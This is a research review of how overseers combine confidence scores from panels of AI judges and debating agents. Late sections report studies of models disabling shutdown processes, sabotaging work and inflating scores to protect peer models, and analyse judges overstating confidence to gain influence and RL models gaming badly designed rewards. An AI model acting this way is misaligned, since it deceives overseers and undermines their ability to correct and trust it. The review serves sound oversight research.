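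Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, let the overseer adjust how much confidence matters. Each vote has a weight proportional to exp(c/T), where T is a constant called the temperature. A very high T gives a majority vote, and a T near zero gives the maximum-confidence rule. If the five votes in the first example came from one model, the first answer's share of the weight would be:

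| T | Share of the weight for the first answer |
|---|---|
| very high | 60% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 6% |

Adding five points to all five reports would multiply every weight by the same factor and leave these shares unchanged. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose T separately for each model and each way of measuring confidence, using a tenth of the questions. A panel also needs a correction for each member. *MARGIN* (2026), for example, multiplies each model's stated confidence by that model's own calibration factor before adding the votes.

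Across nine models and four sets of questions, a vote among ten answers weighted by confidence was as accurate as a vote among about 19 unweighted ones. When both votes used ten answers, weighting improved accuracy by about 1%. These results used the most effective measure of confidence, the probability the model gave to a token marking its answer as correct.

The best-calibrated measure, a yes or no from the model about its own answer, was the least useful for weighting. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% on hard ones. If it reports 95% confidence in every answer to an easy question and 5% in every answer to a hard one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help choose between two answers to the same question. They therefore took pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong,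 and counted how often the right one had the higher confidence. The rate was 62% for the best measure on this test and 52% for the yes-or-no measure, where chance is 50%.

A later study found no reliable gain from weighting. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, took eight answers per question from each of eight open models and tested seven weighting methods on five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations of model, method and benchmark significantly beat a majority vote after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five would have done so, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weighted and unweighted votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the majority vote was right in all the other disagreements, weighting raised overall accuracy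 by about 0.2 percentage points.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Althoubi's benchmarks had between 83 and 500 questions each, too few to reliably detect an improvement of 1%. The models Althoubi tested were also stronger. On one set of mathematics problems, the reasoning models were already about 95% accurate with a single answer, so there were few errors for voting to correct. GPT-4.1-nano was 73% accurate and had much more room to improve.

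Althoubi also found that what a confidence score indicates can change even within one model. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, a high probability on the answer token was a sign of a right answer when the reasoning mode was off, but of a wrong answer when it was on. An overseer who set the weights in one mode and used them in the other would give more weight to the model's errors.

The maximum-confidence rule also did worse than confidence weighting in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which tested both on trivia questions that a model answered 16 times each. A single answer was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the most confident answer, 78.6% for the majority vote and 79.1% for the confidence-weighted vote. At least one of the 16 answers was right on 87.2% of questions, so even the confidence-weighted vote missed an available correct answer on 8.1% of them.

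Running one judge several times can work better than polling a panel. On JudgeBench, a majority vote over ten runs of DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.4%, higher than any of the panel votes and up from 76.9% for a single run. Ten runs of GPT-4.1, which nearly always repeats its verdict, scored no higher than a single run.

### A model that reads the judges' reasons

Voting does not use the judges' explanations. Tian and colleagues added another model, which they call a fuser, that receives the question, both answers, and each judge's choice, confidence and explanation, then makes its own decision. They instruct it to note the confidence scores but focus on the quality of the explanations.

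They tried twelve models as fusers on JudgeBench. The results for six of them show how much the choice matters:

| Model | Accuracy as a single judge | Accuracy as fuser |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 49.7% |

Four of the twelve judges beat the majority vote's 80.0%, one matched it and seven did worse. The twelve judges averaged 73.3%. When Qwen3 disagreed with the majority, it was right on 34 of 46 pairs, while GPT-4o was right on six of 118.

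A model's accuracy as a judge poorly predicted how well it worked as a fuser, combining other judges' views. GPT-4.1-mini was a mediocre judge but one of the best fusers, while DeepSeek-R1 did worse with the panel's explanations than without them. An overseer would therefore need labelled examples to choose a fuser. Qwen3's lead is probably somewhat inflated because it was the best of twelve on the same 350 pairs.

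The experiment also doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, because the fuser examines both answers itself and so acts as an additional judge that has access to the others' votes. A comparison with a fuser given only the votes and confidence scores would separate the two effects. Qwen3's 86.3% was only three pairs better than ten runs of DeepSeek-R1 without a fuser.

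## Stated confidence in debate

Researchers use the word "debate" for two designs. In the first, several AI agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, revise their own answers and then vote. Each agent can also give a figure for how sure it is, which the other agents read while they revise and the overseer can use to weight the final vote.

Debate is a method of oversight in which two debaters argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The debaters can state how likely they are to win, and the judge can state how likely its ruling is to be right, but only the judge's figure is about whether the answer is true.

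### Agents that confer before voting

In *ReConcile*, Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) had ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 discuss each question for up to three rounds. Each model gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. In the next round it read all the answers with their explanations and confidence figures, along with examples of human explanations that had corrected the other models' mistakes. The team's answer was the one with the largest total weight

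Σ f(pᵢ)

where the sum runs over the agents that chose the answer, pᵢ is an agent's stated confidence and f is a fixed function that recalibrates it.

Without the rescaling function f, a confidence-weighted vote among three agents can't let one agent outvote the other two if every agent states at least 50%. For example, two agents who state 80% beat a third who states 100% by 1.6 to 1. If f turned 80% into 0.4 and left 100% at 1, the third agent would win by 1 to 0.8. But f is the same for every model, so it can't correct for a model that states high confidence more readily than the others do.

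The confidence figures added little. On 100 questions that require several steps of reasoning, the full system was right 79.0% of the time, compared with 77.7% without confidence. That difference is about as large as the variation between runs. Using three copies of ChatGPT instead of three different models lowered accuracy by 6.8 percentage points. By the third round the agents agreed on every question, so the weights could no longer change the result.

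### Why confidence might steer a discussion

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect more from confidence. It starts from a model by Choi and colleagues in which identical agents treat one another's answers as evidence. Each agent keeps a tally of points for every possible answer and chooses an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of all the points. After each round, the agent adds one point to an answer's tally for every agent that chose it.

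Suppose there are five agents, and the right answer has 6 of the 10 points in each agent's tally. On average three agents will choose it, which brings it to 9 of 15 points, still 60%. Luck can move the share up or down in any one discussion, but on average talking doesn't make the agents more likely to be right.

Zhu and colleagues change one step. Each answer now adds the agent's stated confidence to the tally instead of a full point. The effect depends on how confidence relates to correctness:

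| Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average share of the right answer after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 57.5% |

They prove that the agents' expected belief in the right answer never falls from one round to the next, and sometimes rises, if the agents are identical, each reads all the others, and confidence is positively correlated with correctness. An experimenter can arrange the first two conditions, but the third is in dispute, and whether weighted debate works depends on it.

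The correlation also has to hold within each question, as in any weighted vote among copies of one model. If all the copies state the same confidence on a question, their weights are equal and the discussion doesn't drift toward the right answer, even if their confidence separates easy questions from hard ones well. AUROC computed over a mixture of questions can't reveal this problem.

### Training agents to satisfy the assumption

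Zhu and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to state their confidence more accurately and to use the confidence that others stated. On difficult questions, training raised AUROC from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen and from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama. Calibration error fell from 22 to 15 points for Qwen and from 26 to 17 for Llama. The assumption therefore held only weakly for these models before training, at least across questions.

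Five copies of each trained model then debated for five rounds. Averaged over six benchmarks, debate beat a majority vote without discussion by a little over one point for Qwen and about 2.5 points for Llama. Some of this gain could come simply from training the models to combine answers, so Zhu and colleagues also trained versions that did this without confidence. When both versions started from a deliberately varied set of answers, the one that used confidence scored about two points higher for Qwen and one point higher for Llama.

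These gains fit the theorem but don't show that its mechanism produced them. During training, the agents began to ignore one another and write only a final answer. The experimenters countered this by rewarding words such as "agent", "convinced" and "skeptical", which an agent can write without weighing anyone's confidence.

### Following the more confident agent

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, tested a system called ConfMAD, which needs no such training. GPT-4o-mini and a partner, either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4, answered a question and then discussed it for two rounds, reading each other's confidence. The system returned the answer of the more confident agent, which is the maximum-confidence rule. Lin and Hooi ran it with raw confidence and with Platt scaling, a correction that fits a curve from confidence to accuracy on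 separate questions. These are the accuracies when the agents stated their confidence in words:

| Partner and benchmark | No confidence | Raw confidence | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BIGGSM (arithmetic) | 62.1% | 60.8% | 65.5% |
| Llama, BBH (reasoning) | 73.0% | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama, MMLU (academic subjects) | 78.3% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| Llama, MATH | 69.3% | 73.0% | 72.5% |
| Phi, BIGGSM | 69.3% | 70.8% | 73.0% |
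| Phi, BBH | 73.8% | 76.0% | 78.1% |
| Phi, MMLU | 80.5% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| Phi, MATH | 75.5% | 78.4% | 78.4% |

Confidence added 3.6 points of accuracy on average with Platt scaling and 2.4 points without it. In five of the eight cases, removing Platt scaling changed accuracy by half a point or less. A cruder correction, which sorts confidence figures into bins, did worse than no correction in seven of the eight.

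The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of confidence. Without stated confidence, the system picked an answer at random whenever the two agents still disagreed, so any informative tie-breaker would have helped. But the agents' own answers also improved. Llama's final accuracy on BBH rose from 69.3% to 75.0% when it could see and state confidence, which tie-breaking can't explain.

ConfMAD also provides evidence that the maximum-confidence rule is less reliable after agents discuss a question than before. Lin and Hooi took the MMLU questions on which GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 disagreed and one of them was right, and counted how often the right agent was the more confident. With raw token probabilities, the rate was 61% before the discussion and 27% after one round. With Platt scaling, it fell from 67% to 57%.

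A plausible explanation is that discussion settles the disagreements in which the right agent is clearly more confident, leaving those in which a wrong agent is confident. In these remaining cases, the rule does worse than a coin toss. Lin and Hooi fitted their corrections only to answers given before the discussion. An overseer who plans to use confidence after a discussion should fit the correction to answers given after it.

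### Teams in which everyone is certain

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied teams of ten copies of one small model (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B), with no training in how to state confidence. Over three rounds, each copy read the answers, reasons and confidence of the other nine, with the most confident first. The team then took the most common answer and used total confidence only to break ties.

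On a set of hard arithmetic problems, Ministral agents reported an average confidence of 98.1 out of 100 after debate but were right 14.4% of the time. Before discussion, the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.08 for Qwen, 0.17 for Ministral and 0.02 for Llama. In more than half of the Qwen teams and more than half of the Ministral teams, all ten agents reported the same confidence. In the tally model, these teams are in the middle row of the first table, where confidence has no effect.

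Debate also left confidence less informative than solitary revision did. As a control, Bertalanič and Fortuna asked agents to reconsider their answers without seeing anyone else's. This table shows how many points more confident the right agents were than the wrong ones at the end:

| Model | Arithmetic, after debate | Arithmetic, revising alone | Academic subjects, after debate | Academic subjects, revising alone |
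|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Ministral | 1.9 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama | 7.4 | 9.3 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The gap was narrower after debate in all six comparisons. Debating teams were also less accurate than teams whose members revised alone, although for Llama the difference could be chance. The largest difference was for Ministral on arithmetic, where debating teams got 20.7% of answers right and teams whose members revised alone got 48.3%. Agents mostly moved toward the majority. On the academic questions, Qwen agents gave the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time and the most confident peer's answer 79.1% of the time.

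This is strong evidence against weighting the votes of untrained copies of a small model, but weaker evidence about other teams. Bertalanič and Fortuna used one prompt for revision, one team size and no reasoning models. In their larger test, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen on arithmetic, conformity was even higher (95.4%) and debate again brought no gain. Lin and Hooi paired different models, which can differ in confidence, whereas copies of one model often don't. None of these experiments used the leading models of 2026, some of which state much more informative confidence when judging.

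### Counting shared evidence once

An overseer may want a confidence figure for the team's answer. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, studied this with 30 pairings of open models. They first calibrated each agent on labelled examples. An agent then kept its revised answer only if the discussion raised its confidence by more than a fitted threshold, and otherwise returned to its original answer.

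If the two agents agree, the system adds their log-odds. If they disagree, it takes the more confident agent's answer and subtracts the other agent's log-odds from that agent's. The resulting confidence scores ranked right answers above wrong ones better than those from a single agent or an ordinary debate, but they were too high. Once the agents have read each other's reasoning, their confidence no longer rests on separate evidence.

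Elahi and colleagues correct this by multiplying the combined log-odds by a discount w between 0 and 1, fitted on labelled examples. If two agents agree on an answer with 80% confidence each, their combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. With w = 0.5, the combined confidence returns to 80%, as if the second agent had added nothing. The discount changes how much the overseer should trust the result, but never which answer is chosen or how the answers rank.

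### Debaters that both expect to win

In a debate before a judge, the debaters' confidence is a forecast of the ruling. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy questions among ten language models. Each debater gave three speeches, and after each one it privately stated its chance of winning. Three further experiments had each model debate a copy of itself:

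| Setting | After the opening speech | After the closing speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies, told that the odds are 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Copies, with confidence shown to the opponent | 63.5% | 74.2% |

Half of all debaters lose, so their stated confidence in winning would average 50% if it were calibrated. Average confidence started above 50% in three of the four settings and moved further from 50% in all four, even though the debaters read the other side's arguments in between. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended more than 75% confident that they would win.

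Prasad and Nguyen slightly overstate the case when they call that last result logically impossible. Each debater stated its confidence after writing its own latest speech but before seeing the opponent's, so two debaters with strong speeches could both have good reason to expect a win. The averages are better evidence, because calibrated debaters would not expect to win 83% of the time, however their information differed.

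One exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose stated confidence went from 65% to 64% in debates against other models. Instructing debaters to consider how the opponent could win reduced the average rise in confidence to about 3 percentage points.

An overseer should give these figures no weight in deciding which answer is right. When two debaters argue for opposite answers, at least one answer is wrong, yet on this evidence both debaters would report about 80% confidence. Better calibration would not solve the problem, because a debater that knows the judge favours long arguments could be correctly confident of winning with a false answer.

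### The judge's confidence

The judge's confidence is more useful in principle, but there is little research on its calibration in debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the result in its title, which concerns the accuracy of rulings. Its transcript format can also be used to test confidence. Two debaters argue for different answers over several rounds, and the experimenters can swap the order of the answers and arguments without changing their content. If a judge puts 90% on whichever answer comes first, its two rulings contradict each other and at least one confident ruling is wrong. Its two probabilities for each answer average 50%.

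In the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the solver's reward depended on how consistently one judge ruled in its favor. If a false argument persuaded the judge every time, the solver would receive the full reward for a wrong solution.

Prasad and Nguyen weighted six judges by confidence. The judges were two copies each of three models, and the side with the higher total confidence won. The judges were unanimous in only 23 of the 60 debates, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the time for no clear reason. Prasad and Nguyen had no independent record of who deserved to win, so they could not check the verdicts, and they did not rely on them.

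The instructions to the judges also defined confidence as the margin of victory, from 51 for the narrowest win to 100 for a decisive one. This figure is not the probability that the ruling is right, because a judge can be certain that a debate was close. Weighting votes by confidence could decide only three-to-three splits, of which there were seven. In a four-to-two split, the majority would always win, since four judges at 51 total 204 and two dissenters at 100 total only 200.

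The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues compared a simple majority with a confidence-weighted vote among three or seven debate judges. Confidence had slightly more room to change the result in the panels of seven, where three dissenters at 100% win only if the other four average less than 75%. Both studies weighted votes in proportion to confidence, so neither tests log-odds weights or the maximum-confidence rule, under which one sure judge can overrule several others.

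Those stronger rules have another problem in debate. Judges of the same debate read the same arguments, so adding their log-odds would count that evidence once for each judge. An overseer could fit a discount like Elahi and colleagues' to past debates with known answers, or give each judge a separate debate on the same question. Separate debates would reduce the overlap, but the same debaters might repeat a persuasive mistake in each one.

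## Why a judge might overstate its confidence

A rule that gives confident judges more weight rewards them for claiming more confidence than they have. Whether an AI judge would respond to that reward depends on how its developers built, trained and selected it. Some training methods make models overconfident even when nothing rewards them for influence.

### How a bigger claim earns more weight

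Under precision weighting, a judge that states precision t gets the weight

w = t / (t + T)

where T is the total precision that the other judges state. The weight rises at the rate T/(t + T)², which is always positive, so a bigger claim always earns more weight. The judge's true error variance doesn't appear in the formula.

In the earlier three-judge example, judge C has a true standard deviation of 2 and should get 11% of the weight. If it claims a standard deviation of 0.5, it gets 67%, and if it claims 0.1, it gets 98%. If C's only objective is influence, no claim is best, because claiming a smaller standard deviation would always increase its weight a little.

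Caring about accuracy as well doesn't make honesty the best policy. Suppose A and B are honest, and C's payoff is its weight minus the error variance of the combined score, which is

V = 4w² + ½(1 − w)²

The variance V is lowest at C's honest weight of 1/9, but C's payoff is highest at 2/9, which C gets by claiming a standard deviation of 1.32. That claim doubles C's weight and raises V only from 0.44 to 0.50. A small exaggeration barely changes V but still adds weight. A judge that values its influence at all therefore gains from some exaggeration, no matter how much more it values accuracy.

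If the other judges respond by overstating their own confidence, the claims escalate. In this table, each judge in turn claims half the smallest standard deviation claimed so far. In the last row, the overseer has set a minimum of 0.1.

| Claims of A, B and C | Weights | Variance the panel reports | Actual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 (true) | 44%, 44%, 11% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 17%, 17%, 67% | 0.17 | 1.83 |
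| 0.25, 1, 0.5 | 76%, 5%, 19% | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 0.25, 0.125, 0.5 | 19%, 76%, 5% | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 | 5%, 19%, 76% | 0.003 | 2.36 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.003 | 0.67 |

The minimum stops judges from claiming ever smaller values, but it doesn't make them honest, because each judge gets the most weight by claiming exactly 0.1, whatever the others do. The judges then all have equal weight, and the panel reports a variance 200 times too small.

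Other rules reward exaggeration to different degrees. In a confidence-weighted vote, a judge that is 60% sure can claim to be 100% sure, but this raises its weight by two-thirds at most. Log-odds weights and the maximum-confidence rule have no such limit.

### Does an AI judge have anything to gain?

One objection is that most AI judges have no stake in how much weight their verdicts get. A typical judge is a fixed model that grades an item and stops. It does not change if the overseer ignores its verdict, and it may have no information about being on a panel.

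Telling a model about an incentive may not change its behaviour either. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) told debating agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise their total. The agents switched from right answers to wrong ones about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

This reply holds for a fixed model with no stake in the outcome, but it doesn't cover a service whose owner profits from its influence, a model trained or selected to prevail over other judges, or a model with its own goals for the outcome.

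### Services paid for their influence

If separate companies run the judges as services, the companies are the ones with a motive to overstate confidence. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, warn that independent services may exaggerate their confidence to gain influence or rewards, but they don't report a case of it. Exaggerating would be easy, though. Hsiao lowered judges' stated confidence by changing the prompt, and a company could presumably use a prompt to raise it.

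People who sell advice respond to this incentive. In the experiments in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, advisers were overconfident, and their overconfidence helped them sell. Competition between advisers increased the overconfidence. According to a press account reposted by Crossing Wall Street as *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, the advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on, except when buyers could only accept or refuse a single adviser.

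Rewarding experts for a good reputation doesn't necessarily make their reports honest. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses an expert who wants to appear well informed. The expert typically does best by not reporting truthfully, even when the evaluator later sees the true outcome.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, give a simple example in which the method of scoring past reports is at fault. After each outcome, the overseer reduces an expert's weight in proportion to the distance between the reported probability and the result, which is 0 or 1. If an expert believes an event has probability b and reports p, the expected distance is

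b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = b + p(1 − 2b)

Suppose an expert's penalty is the gap between the probability it reports and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is then a straight line in the reported probability, so the best report is always 0 or 1. An expert who is 70% sure expects a penalty of 0.42 if it reports 70% and 0.30 if it claims certainty. An expert who believes 49% should report 0. If a second expert is certain that the event will happen and reports 1, the overseer sees a tie, although the two experts' true beliefs average about 75%.

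Commercial pressure can also lead forecasters to report less certainty than they have. Roughgarden and Schrijvers cite weather forecasters who report a 5% chance of rain as 25%, because customers dislike unexpected rain.

### Training and selection that favour judges who prevail

A judge can come to overstate its confidence without any motive to do so. Suppose a developer has no known answers, so it keeps the judges that agree most often with the panel's final verdict. In the earlier panel, two honest judges are right 80% of the time, and a third is right 60% of the time but always claims 98% confidence. Log-odds weights let the third judge decide every item, so it agrees with the panel 100% of the time. If the judges' errors are independent, the other two each agree with the panel only 56% of the time, so the developer would discard them and keep the least accurate judge.

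Models trained with reinforcement learning can find such opportunities too. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions and state their confidence. Under one badly designed reward, an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success scored −0.30 on average, while a wrong answer given with almost no confidence scored about zero. On the hardest questions in one set, accuracy fell to 2%, compared with 21% under a reward for correctness alone. Some models learned to answer "Unknown" with zero confidence.

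The experiment shows that training can teach a model to report whatever confidence is rewarded most, even when doing so makes its answers worse. The models were not judges, and their reward did not depend on influence. But if a developer rewarded a judge for prevailing over the others, the same process could teach it to claim certainty.

Selecting judges by score can favour exaggeration even when the developer has the right answers. An overseer who tests several judges and keeps only the top scorer runs a winner-take-all contest. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) show that in such a contest a forecaster's best report can differ from its true belief, even under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

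Suppose one judge estimates that an answer has an 80% chance of being acceptable, and a rival reports 90%. If the first judge reports 80%, it has a 20% chance of beating its rival by its own estimate, because it wins only when the answer is unacceptable. Reporting 91% raises that chance to 80%, because it then wins whenever the answer is acceptable. The exaggeration worsens its expected Brier score only slightly, from 0.160 to 0.172.

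This calculation requires a good guess at the rival's report. Witkowski and colleagues describe how Andrew Landgraf made such guesses when he created the winning model in a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games. He modelled the other entrants' submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues also prove that a contest must pick its winner partly by chance if truthful reporting is always to be strictly the best strategy. In a long test on independent items, a calibrated judge would almost certainly outscore an exaggerating copy of itself, so the incentive to exaggerate is greatest in short tests and for judges that would otherwise expect to lose.

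### Judges with aims of their own

A judge might also favour a particular outcome, such as a good grade for another AI system. It would then have a reason to seek influence over the items that affect that outcome, even if nobody trained it to prevail over the other judges or rewarded it for doing so.

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges change their verdicts when told what will happen to the model they grade. Three judges rated the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The prompt either mentioned no consequences or added one sentence saying that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

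The judges usually became more lenient when the prompt mentioned consequences of their scores. The largest change was in a version of DeepSeek-R1. It flagged 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful responses when the prompt mentioned no consequences, and 23.3% when the prompt said high scores would lead to deployment. A keyword search of its written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in 4,560 judgments.

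Gupta and colleagues expected the prospect of deployment to make judges stricter. They interpret the leniency they found instead as a trained tendency to avoid conflict rather than reasoning about consequences. But a judge that favoured the model it was judging would also be lenient, since a high score gets that model deployed. The pattern is also a little weaker than their count of 58 lenient comparisons out of 72 suggests, because that count includes comparisons with no change, such as one in which the judge had never flagged any of the responses.

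There is more direct evidence that models sometimes protect one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports this behaviour in every model it tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models introduced errors into their work or disabled shutdown processes, although their users had not asked them to protect another model. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists inflating scores among the ways models protect one another.

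These findings make it plausible that a judge could have a stake in an outcome. They don't show a judge exaggerating its confidence to influence that outcome, because they concern verdicts and actions rather than stated confidence.

Such exaggeration would be hard to detect from average calibration figures. If a judge gave 990 calibrated verdicts and ten wrong ones at 99% confidence, those ten would add only about one percentage point to the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy. If a service inflated its judge's confidence on every item to gain more weight, the exaggeration would be much easier to detect.

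### Overconfidence without a strategy

Ordinary training can explain much of the overconfidence in AI judges. Developers often train models on problems with known answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer gets 0 however confident the model was.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on questions about supplied texts, some with relevant passages missing, then tested it on similar questions and on six other benchmarks:

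| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions, before training | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 |
| Similar questions, after training | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 |
| Other benchmarks, before training | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
| Other benchmarks, after training | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |

The figures after training match those of a model that reports 100% confidence in every answer. Such a model's calibration error equals its error rate, and its AUROC is 0.5. Before training, the model's average confidence can't have been above about 93% on either test. Calibration on the similar questions therefore improved only because the model got more of them right. On the other benchmarks, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse.

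Damani and colleagues asked the model for its confidence only when they tested it, so training did not reward it for claiming certainty, and the higher figures were a side effect. Tan and colleagues compared a reward for correctness alone with rewards that took confidence into account, and they also found the most overconfidence under the reward for correctness alone.

Preference training can favour confidence more directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to answers and gave them to reward models. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with high confidence, even if people had rejected that answer. A language model trained on such rewards can get a higher reward by sounding more confident.

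Leng and colleagues found that language models' confidence scores clustered near the top of the scale after preference training but covered a wider range before it. They then taught a reward model to prefer low confidence on bad answers. Language models trained with this corrected reward model were better calibrated than those trained with the original, which supports the view that the original reward model's preference for high confidence partly caused the overconfidence.

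The evidence on preference training is mixed. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes reward models that gave negative scores to hedged statements. It also cites a 2023 finding that, after preference training, models' numerical confidence became better calibrated but their token probabilities became worse calibrated.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the inflated confidence in instruction-tuned models to a small set of internal components that are insensitive to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting only ten of these components greatly improved calibration. The paper suggests that later stages of training may strengthen this mechanism, but it did not compare models before and after those stages.

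A judge that overstates its confidence out of habit gets extra weight, just as a strategic one does. An overseer's correction fitted to past verdicts can work on a fixed habit, but a company that profits from its judge's influence can raise the judge's stated confidence again to cancel the correction.

### Whether exposed errors cost an adviser its influence

Overconfidence would be less of a problem if it made a judge less credible. Experiments on people suggest that it does, provided that others find out about the errors.

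Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested how confidence and errors affect the credibility of courtroom witnesses in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). Jarrett (2007) describes the two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students read versions of a trial transcript and found a confident witness more credible than an uncertain one, but this reversed when the witness had made a mistake. In the other, 103 people compared two witnesses to a car accident. They first favoured the confident witness, but switched to the uncertain one after learning that both had been wrong about something else that day.

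In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested what happens when errors are harder to discover. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs, received advice from fictional advisers and could then revise their estimates. Confident advisers claimed about 95% confidence and unconfident ones about 30%. Each adviser was either right on five photographs in a row or wrong on all five.

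In the first study, 184 participants saw the true weight after each photograph. They rated confident advisers lower than those who were not confident when the advice was wrong (2.23 against 2.84 out of 5), but higher when it was accurate (4.00 against 3.67).

A second study, with 377 participants, varied whether people could find out if the advice was right. Sah and colleagues measured influence as the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that participants moved:

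| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of unconfident advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Available for a fee | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

With free feedback, accuracy mattered more, and the difference in how closely participants followed confident and unconfident advisers could be due to chance. Without feedback, participants followed confident advisers much more closely than unconfident ones, and accurate advisers had no advantage. Even with free feedback, advisers who were wrong every time moved participants about halfway toward their estimates.

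When participants had to pay for feedback, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. An overseer who accepts confident verdicts and rechecks only the doubtful ones also checks confident judges less, and so is least likely to find the errors that would discredit an overconfident judge.

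## Shared errors and answers optimised against the judges

A well-calibrated judge with no motive to exaggerate can still mislead an overseer who uses its confidence to choose answers or train a model. Calibration is an average over the answers used to measure it. Selection and training shift the mix of answers towards those the judge rates too highly.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to each of 100 questions, and a judge rates its confidence in each answer. On each of 80 easy questions, the judge reports 95% confidence in 19 answers, all of them right. On each of the 20 hard questions, it reports 95% confidence in four answers, all of them wrong. It reports lower confidence in all the other answers. Of the 1,600 answers rated at 95%, 1,520 are right, so the judge's confidence matches its accuracy. But if the overseer keeps one top-rated answer per question, only 80% of the kept answers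 are right, because hard questions account for 5% of the answers rated at 95% but 20% of those kept.

Training can do more harm, because the model can learn to produce whatever misled the judge. If the 80 wrong answers all contained an invented citation, a model rewarded for the judge's confidence could learn to invent citations for every question, and the judge would still report 95% confidence.

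### Shared error and disagreement

More judges help only against mistakes that the judges don't have in common. In the simplest case that Afrin and Shihab analyse, judge j's error on an answer is c + uⱼ, where c is the same for every judge and uⱼ is that judge's own. If these parts are independent and J judges have equal weight, then

error variance of the average = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

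Disagreement, here the variance of the judges' scores, depends only on the separate errors, while the shared error passes into the average at full size. Two invented panels of four judges show the difference:

| Panel | Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.925 |
| Mostly separate errors | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.325 |

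The second panel disagrees nine times as much, but its average is far more accurate.

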